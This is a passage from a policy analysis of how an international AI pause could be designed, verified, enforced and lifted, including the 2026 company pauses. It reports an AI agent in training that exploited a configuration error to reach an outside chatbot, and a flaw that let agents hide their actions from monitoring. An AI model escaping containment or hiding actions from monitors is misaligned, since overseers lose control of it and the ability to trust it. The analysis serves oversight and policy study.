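The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the 10^25 threshold in EU law and would have ruled out DeepSeek's V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. States have agreed to limits below what they already had before, as in a 1922 naval treaty that required the US and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

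Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

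The draft also bans research into better AI chips and more efficient training methods, because these advances would make its compute limits outdated. This ban would be the hardest part to defend in an American court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether blocking publication in this way was constitutional.

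Two bodies would run the treaty. An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, it could also change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Consensus may be the only arrangement that both governments would accept, but it seriously weakens surprise inspections, because these need the council's approval and either the US or China could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting the US and China each do their own verification, including with satellites and spies.

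### The "pause button" scheme

*Toward a Global Regime* focuses more on the mechanisms of a pause than on who would run it. It groups eleven mechanisms into technical, tracing and regulatory categories, and argues that a pause needs all three.

The technical part includes the expiring licences and limits on connections between chips described earlier. It also caps the total compute that goes into a model. A small supervising processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip, would attach a digital receipt to every result, recording the computation used to produce it. The next chip to use that result would add its own computation to the total, and the chips would stop once the total reached the limit. A developer might still get around the cap by splitting a run into pieces that looked unrelated.

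Another mechanism, model locking, would make chips encrypt a model during training. The developer could test the model but would need a key from an oversight body to release it. This would do little to restrain a company that wanted the model only for its own research. In 2025 *Toward a Global Regime* estimated that licences delivered through software updates could be ready within a year, model locking in one to five years and the sealed processors in several years.

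The tracing part uses the chip register and the customer checks at cloud companies, both described earlier. It adds a register of the machines, specialised gases and packaging equipment that chip factories need. Tracking these supplies would make it harder to produce AI chips in secret.

The regulatory part consists of export controls and production quotas. Each chip-making country would divide its quota among its manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production limits for controlled drugs. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its access to chipmaking tools.

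Building the limits into chips would reduce how much states had to trust one another. But China makes some of its own chips and could leave the sealed processor out of them. The scheme suggests that a body under the G7, the OECD or the UN could set export rules, but China may not accept rules written by the G7. The draft treaty addresses this by giving China a veto, and the treaty's inspectors could use the pause button's tools.

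### Steps against a state that breaks or refuses the pause

Under the draft treaty, a member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the council could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could choose from increasingly severe responses, some of which could also apply to a state that never joined.

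| Step | What other states do | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Demand an explanation and an inspection | Days | Training can continue in the meantime |
| Loss of chips | Stop deliveries or demand that the state hand over hardware | Months or more | Installed chips keep running unless the state gives them up |
| Sanctions | Restrict trade, freeze assets, ban travel | Months to years | Large economies can bear them or retaliate |
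| Sabotage | Disable a data centre through a cyberattack | Hours, after long preparation | The target can rebuild or strike back |
| Force | Seize or destroy the chips | Hours or days | War |

The early steps may be too slow. Even if the council decided at once, six days could pass between the complaint and the inspectors' arrival. By the draft's figures, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, five times the limit. A government that feared a rival's training run might not wait for the draft's deadlines, even though they are short by diplomatic standards.

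*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) classed about a third of the sanctions it studied as at least partly successful, though critics such as Robert Pape think the true share is much lower. The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, as it did after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. It cannot do so against the US or China, because each can veto its resolutions.

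The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Any member with "credible evidence" could act alone, against another member or an outsider, and the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

These provisions have a weak legal basis. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act first, but many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it.

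### Whether threats of force steady or endanger a pause

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to state the threat openly because fear of the technology will not stop a government that sees superintelligence as a prize. But that government has little to gain from trying to build it if it expects to lose its data centre before the model is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers' ability to sabotage one another's AI projects already provides some deterrence, even without a treaty.

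A threat of force has brought a state into an arms-control treaty before. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the US threatened to strike Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

Attacking a country's facilities can make its remaining work harder to monitor, as happened in Iran. The US and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. The two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing damaged the programme, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so the outside world could see less of what remained. A country that feared strikes on its data centres might likewise hide its chips in small underground sites and refuse inspections.

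A government could also bomb a data centre by mistake, because one running a climate simulation can look like one training a model. That could start a war even though nobody had broken the pause. The risk is greatest between the US and China, because both have nuclear weapons. Neither could be confident that the other would keep its promise not to retaliate.

Threats of force are therefore most believable against small states without nuclear weapons. Between the US and China, the main penalty would be that the other side resumed racing. In the illustrative example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, mutual restraint was worth 2.5 to each country, racing alone 3.2 and a mutual race 1.0. If *p* is the chance that the other country discovers a breach in time to start racing too, cheating does not pay as long as

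3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* < 2.5

which holds if *p* is above about 32%. On these numbers, fairly modest detection would be enough without any threat of force. It would not be enough if the cheater could gain a decisive lead before the other side reacted.

### What carries over from the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 parties. Five of them may keep nuclear weapons. The others renounce them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The treaty is only one reason the number has stayed this low, since alliances also persuaded countries such as Germany and Japan that they did not need their own.

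Two features of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would carry over well to an AI pause. The treaty controls a scarce material, enriched uranium or plutonium, as a pause would control chips, and it offers members something in return. Under the draft AI treaty, members could buy chips and run existing models, while outsiders could not. Taiwan is a smaller but useful precedent. It is not a party to the nuclear treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the US, and it could accept inspections of its chip factories in the same way.

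The central bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not work for an AI pause, because it lets the strongest countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. A pause has to restrain the countries leading in AI first. It also has to be stricter than the treaty, which survived North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 and its later nuclear tests, because a single state leaving a pause might bring everyone back into the race.

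The draft requires any state that leaves to give a year's notice and, during that year, to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. But a government that has decided to build superintelligence is unlikely to hand over the chips it needs. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as giving the US and China switches to shut down each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries.

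### What carries over from the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because it applies the same ban to all its 193 members. They have destroyed every stockpile they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the US finished last, in July 2023. The convention also regulates ordinary companies, since many of the chemicals it covers have civilian uses. Members may not sell some of these chemicals to countries outside the convention, which gives industries in those countries a reason to support joining.

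The Chemical Weapons Convention's record with cheats is much weaker. Investigators found that Syria's air force used sarin again in 2017, more than three years after the country had joined. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council, and the convention's other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. No member had requested a surprise inspection by 2025, although the convention had allowed them for 28 years. A pause treaty could make such inspections routine, so that asking for one would not amount to an accusation.

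Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than frontier AI, which has enormous commercial and military value. Most armies had come to see chemical weapons as of limited use against well-equipped opponents, yet negotiators still needed more than ten years to agree on the convention. Arms control can move faster when leaders want it to. In 1963, after years of failed attempts, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain settled a ban on nuclear tests above ground in less than two weeks of talks. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

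### Diplomacy up to December 2026

No government had made a binding international commitment to pause AI development by early December 2026.

After a summit in Washington in September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". President Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would have to make clear that they meant something much narrower.

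The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America (2026).

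An incident channel could still help. If one of China's AI agents attacked an American company, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident before Washington treated it as an act of war. Scher and colleagues make secure channels part of the second of six stages in a possible path to their treaty. Binding limits come later, after the two countries have exchanged confidential information about their most dangerous systems and notified each other of large training runs.

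On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

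In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He has no power to make countries agree, but on November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

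Many poorer countries want more AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms, and that summit participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. The participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A pause treaty could offer these countries access to computing for permitted uses, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

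### Whether China would comply

Many Americans doubt that China would keep such an agreement. China is behind the US in AI and might use a pause to catch up in secret, perhaps in a military laboratory that no inspector could enter. In 2015 President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither country would steal business secrets through hacking. Chinese hacking of US companies fell for a time, but by 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had broken the promise. Recent smuggling shows that Chinese buyers are determined to get restricted chips, although it broke American rules that China never accepted.

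There is also evidence that China enforces some agreements when others can detect a breach. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts gases that damage the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and a year later they traced at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. The government cracked down, and by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. In this case private companies broke the rule and the state had little to gain from protecting them, whereas a secret government AI project would be more like the hacking.

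China's leaders may have their own reasons for wanting limits. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). A ruling party that controls information closely might also fear a system it could not control. But Xi's statement did not commit him to anything, and a freeze would leave American companies with the better models.

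China has reasons to distrust the US too. In 2018 Trump withdrew the US from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. Scher and colleagues expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips, so their draft does not rely on trust. The US would therefore need to be able to detect a large violation in time, which depends more on the inspection system than on China's intentions.

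### Starting with allies

Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries first agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The US and its allies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not insist on that order, but it has practical advantages. The US and its allies are home to most of the leading developers and control most of the chip supply chain, and they could test the rules and inspections on one another before asking China to accept them.

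How long the allies could slow down without losing their lead depends on how fast China moves:

months until China catches up = *L* / (*c* − *s*)

where *L* is the allies' lead in months, and *c* and *s* are the speeds of China and the allies, as shares of full speed. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months in 2025. If the allies stopped completely and China continued at full speed, it would catch up in six months. If they worked at half speed, it would take 12. In both cases they would have delayed their own progress by only six months, so slowing down more gently would not buy extra delay.

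Chip controls could allow a longer delay. If they held China to 80% of full speed while the allies worked at half speed, China would need 20 months to close a six-month gap (6 / 0.3), and the allies would have delayed their own progress by ten months. The delay would be shorter if Chinese developers learned from the allies' published research or trained on the output of the allies' models.

An alliance that slows China while keeping its own lead may make China less willing to join later, because Beijing could reasonably see the pause as a way to preserve American dominance. Other countries might profit by staying out. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could offer data centres to developers who wanted to leave the countries taking part, though it would need chips from the alliance.

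The Montreal Protocol shows how a small group of states can grow. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined the next year, and eventually every country did. An AI alliance could likewise deny chips to outsiders and offer members computing power for permitted work. But China would give up much more than it did in 1991, because companies already had substitutes for many of the gases and nobody has one for frontier AI.

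## Checking compliance and lifting the pause

A cloud company can count the chip-hours it rents to a customer, but there are no rental records for chips that a company such as Google owns and uses itself. A pause that included China would also need evidence about data centres that no American company supplies. *Toward a Global Regime* compares checking compliance to a tax audit, which looks back over past accounts. However, a pause would need faster checks, because tax can still be collected a year late, but an inspection even a month late may come after a model is finished.

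The table compares six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How soon | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | What staff are training, and why | Days | Nearly everything, including research plans |
| Compute accounts | Whether declared chip-hours add up | About two weeks | How the company divides its compute |
| Site inspection | How many chips a building holds and how they are connected | Hours to days | The size and layout of the data centre |
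| Power and satellite data | Where large data centres are and how much power they use | Months before a new site opens; hours with a meter | Little from satellites, more from meters |
| Sampled training records | Whether chips did the work the company declared | Weeks, once chips keep such records | Very little |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and intentions | Unpredictable | Whatever the person knows |

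### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei calls embedding these evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, the design of its models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research (unrelated to the investment firm), Goodfire and Transluce.

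These evaluators could learn things that power meters don't record, such as a plan to start a training run next week. They could also notice research agents running on chips that the company says are serving customers. But they would find it hard to tell anyone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that information about compute and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

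*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public can miss. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a pause took effect at a factor of two, officials would need to read the private version. A pause law should therefore let evaluators report to the agency without redactions, and the agency could then publish only whether the company had complied.

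*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. But METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, it found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

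That record is some evidence of independence, but a company that meant to break a pause could still revoke the evaluators' access first. The rule could deter this by treating the loss of access as a breach. Evaluators would also need funding that the companies do not control. Anthropic says a pooled fund or government should eventually pay evaluators, but neither arrangement exists yet, so it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly.

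Access is also of little use if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

### Accounts, meters and inspections

Compute accounts like those Dean and Larsen propose would list every job on a company's chips. An auditor can first check that the hours add up to the total available. A developer with 500,000 chips has 168 million chip-hours every two weeks. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the chip from the earlier examples takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or about 4% of that total. Breakdowns and gaps between jobs can easily take up more than that, so a developer could record a prohibited run as idle time.

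Electricity meters would make the hidden run harder to conceal. To finish within the two weeks, it would need about 20,500 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw 29 megawatts, far more than idle chips would. But if the company recorded the run as service to customers, the power use would roughly match its accounts. The auditor would then have to compare the accounts with customers' bills, or use the finer measurements that can distinguish training from other work.

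Inspectors on site can compare serial numbers with a chip register, look for undeclared chips and check whether cables connect the chips into one large cluster. They can also install meters that the company does not control. If inspectors were stationed nearby, they could visit within hours.

Companies and governments would worry about inspectors seeing more than they needed to. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected country cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. An inspector checking an AI pause would need the computers to stay on, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand which readings the inspector could take. Serial numbers and power use reveal the size of a cluster but not how a company trains its models. Military data centres would be harder to open to inspectors, because their size may itself be secret.

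### Watching from outside the country

Analysts can observe data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images and public documents such as building permits, partly by examining the cooling equipment. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, and a site of that size usually takes a year or more to build, so analysts could spot it long before any training began there.

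A cluster of 10,000 chips needs only 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre in satellite images. It could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, but one of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly ten months. Satellites are therefore more useful for enforcing a high compute threshold than a low one. They also cannot show what a data centre is computing, so inspectors would mainly use them to decide where to look.

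### Sampled training records

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without reading a company's code. It is named after a language model from DeepMind and works in four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model.
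3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer shows which declared run each one came from.
4. The inspectors repeat short parts of those runs on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the records are genuine.

If a share *f* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, a sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

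If a developer secretly used 10,000 of its 500,000 chips (2%), a sample of 150 chips would have a 95% chance of catching it. If the developer used 100,000 chips to finish sooner, a sample of 14 would be enough. In both cases, the chips have to keep their fingerprints until the inspectors come.

The method exposes little sensitive information, because a fingerprint does not reveal the model and the trusted computers can report only whether the records match. But it covers only chips that inspectors know about, and AI chips would need new firmware or hardware to keep the logs securely.

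*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Some of the technology did not exist yet or needed tougher testing. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on evaluators, accounts, meters and inspections.

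### Employees who report a breach

A large training run needs staff who know about it. Suppose 200 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. Whistleblowing may therefore become less reliable as AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about a run.

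Protection and rewards can make people more likely to report a breach. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If a developer paid penalties of $500 million a day for a three-day breach, an informant would receive between $150 million and $450 million under the same formula. Rewards that large might also attract false reports, so officials would need to confirm a tip before acting on it.

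None of this would protect an employee of a secret government project abroad. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after a scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

False alarms are a bigger problem if violations are rarer, and the test less accurate, than in the earlier cloud example. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 large jobs, of which 5 are prohibited. Their test catches 90% of prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. On average it produces

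- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 correct alarms
- 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50 false alarms

That makes about 54 alarms, of which fewer than 5 are real. If every alarm automatically cut off a job, 11 of every 12 stopped jobs would be compliant. With 10,000 chips per job at $3 per chip-hour, suspending the compliant jobs for two days would waste about $72 million. Officials might also start to ignore the alarms. Between the US and China, a false alarm could lead one side to resume racing.

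Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm would leave about four correct alarms and two or three false ones, if the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's. A power reading would therefore pair better with an evaluator's report than with another analysis of the same power data. But requiring both tests to agree would also raise the chance of missing at least one of the five prohibited jobs from 41% to 65%.

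As with cloud customers, a first alarm should therefore give the developer a short deadline to explain rather than trigger a cut-off. OpenAI has a similar internal rule. When its monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agency could give a developer several hours and require the developer to preserve its records during that time.

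Automatic cut-offs make more sense when the signal rarely has a harmless explanation and a mistake is easy to reverse. OpenAI now automatically stops a research job if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The company can restart the job itself, whereas a developer cut off by an outside agency would have to wait for permission.

### The company pauses of 2026

Three pauses in 2026 give some evidence of how developers stop and restart frontier work. A single company decided on each of them.

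| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products | The company |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Products already released | The company |
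| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of the next model, delayed by at least six weeks | Other research and products | The company |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's pause in August: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI's own safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, so a rule written in advance seems to have played some part in the decision. OpenAI said the new safeguards were costly and delayed its frontier research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the inference compute it covered.

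On September 20 an AI agent that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. To test its new defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they found. It did not announce that training had resumed until October 23, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. In a coordinated pause, rivals would need to learn of a restart in less than three weeks.

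OpenAI has since built a central system called the Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents it as part of the company's wider safeguards. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Frontier research models also stop if the Control Room fails. The system should be able to halt AI agents and reinforcement learning, which depend on a constant stream of model output, but pretraining would probably need a separate switch.

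The Control Room shows that a developer can stop some frontier work almost at once. In September, however, most of the delay came between noticing the problem and stopping the job, and a faster switch shortens only part of that interval. OpenAI also controls the system. A pause law could require the company to use it to carry out an agency's halt order, with an embedded evaluator confirming that the work had stopped.

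The evaluator could not simply trust the company's logs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

**Anthropic in November.** Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR staff were already inside the company and might have been able to confirm the delay, but the public evidence for it is Amodei's essay.

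All three pauses were partial, and none required a rival to stop. They are better evidence of whether a willing company can stop than of whether an unwilling one would. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

### How a pause can end

A pause can last until developers meet safety conditions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. But OpenAI describes such rigour as something to work towards, and a pause that required it might never end.

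Narrower conditions would be easier to meet. After an escape like the one in September, the agency could require that outsiders try and fail to break the repaired containment, that an auditor approve the compute accounts and that the developer show it can obey a halt order. Meeting these conditions would show that the company had fixed a known problem and that officials could halt its work again, though not that its next model was safe.

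Without a deadline, even a limited condition for lifting a pause can take years to meet. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that might make viruses such as influenza more dangerous, while officials worked out how to review such experiments. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

A fixed expiry date gives companies and lenders certainty and forces officials to justify any extension. But a developer can wait for the date without making anything safer. Many drafters would combine a date with a vote, and the result depends heavily on what happens if the vote fails.

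If the pause continues unless members vote to end it, a minority can keep it in force indefinitely. The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force, and lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Japan, which wanted to hunt whales commercially, left the commission in 2019.

If the pause instead lapses unless members vote to extend it, a single member may be able to end it. EU governments have had to renew most of their economic sanctions on Russia unanimously every six months, and Hungary has repeatedly used the threat of a veto to bargain. Under a treaty that the US and China ran by consensus, either could end the pause by refusing to renew it, which would make both more willing to join. As a compromise, the pause could lift in stages over several months after a failed vote, giving the other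 side time to respond.

Biologists resumed paused research in stages in the 1970s. In 1974, leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that allowed most of this work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments, but still prohibited some experiments.

OpenAI's August pause ended similarly but faster. The company examined workloads one by one and prioritized safety and alignment work when moving them to more secure systems. A coordinated pause could be lifted in stages, first allowing runs up to the size of the largest one before the pause, then larger ones after outside tests. Each stage should open to every compliant developer on the same day. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to press evaluators for an early certificate.

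### The rush after a pause

The jump in capabilities after a pause depends on how many chips and better methods pile up in the meantime. Suppose a pause lasts six months while compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and methods improve sixfold a year. When it ends, a training run that uses the same share of the world's chips for the same time could have

3.3^0.5 × 6^0.5 ≈ 4.4

times the effective compute of one just before the pause. Without a pause, the same gain would have arrived gradually, and developers could have tested several intermediate models. A sudden jump gives them less warning of new dangers.

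This is close to a worst case, because a strict pause would also slow the search for better methods. If methods improved at half the usual exponential rate, the gain would be about 2.8-fold (3.3^0.5 × 6^0.25). If suppliers also stopped delivering chips, it would fall to about 1.6-fold. Limiting chips and experiments as well as training runs would therefore do a lot to prevent a rush, but it would make the pause more burdensome.

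The pause may also improve safety if researchers use it to find better ways to align and monitor models, since developers will then be better prepared for the jump. But the pause may only postpone the danger and then bring it on faster if staff spend most of it preparing the next training run.

An agency could spread out the catch-up by letting each new generation use at most twice the effective compute of the last. A 4.4-fold gain would then take three generations to use up. If each took two months to train and test, the catch-up would last about six months, as long as the pause itself. But effective compute is hard to measure because it depends on how good a company's secret methods are. The agency could limit ordinary compute instead and use capability tests to check whether a model had improved more than expected.

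Developers would strongly resist such limits, especially if they were paying for idle chips. They may therefore be most tempted to cheat in the first weeks after a pause. Evaluators and inspectors should stay in place until the catch-up is over, and the agency should keep its power to stop a run if a test goes badly.
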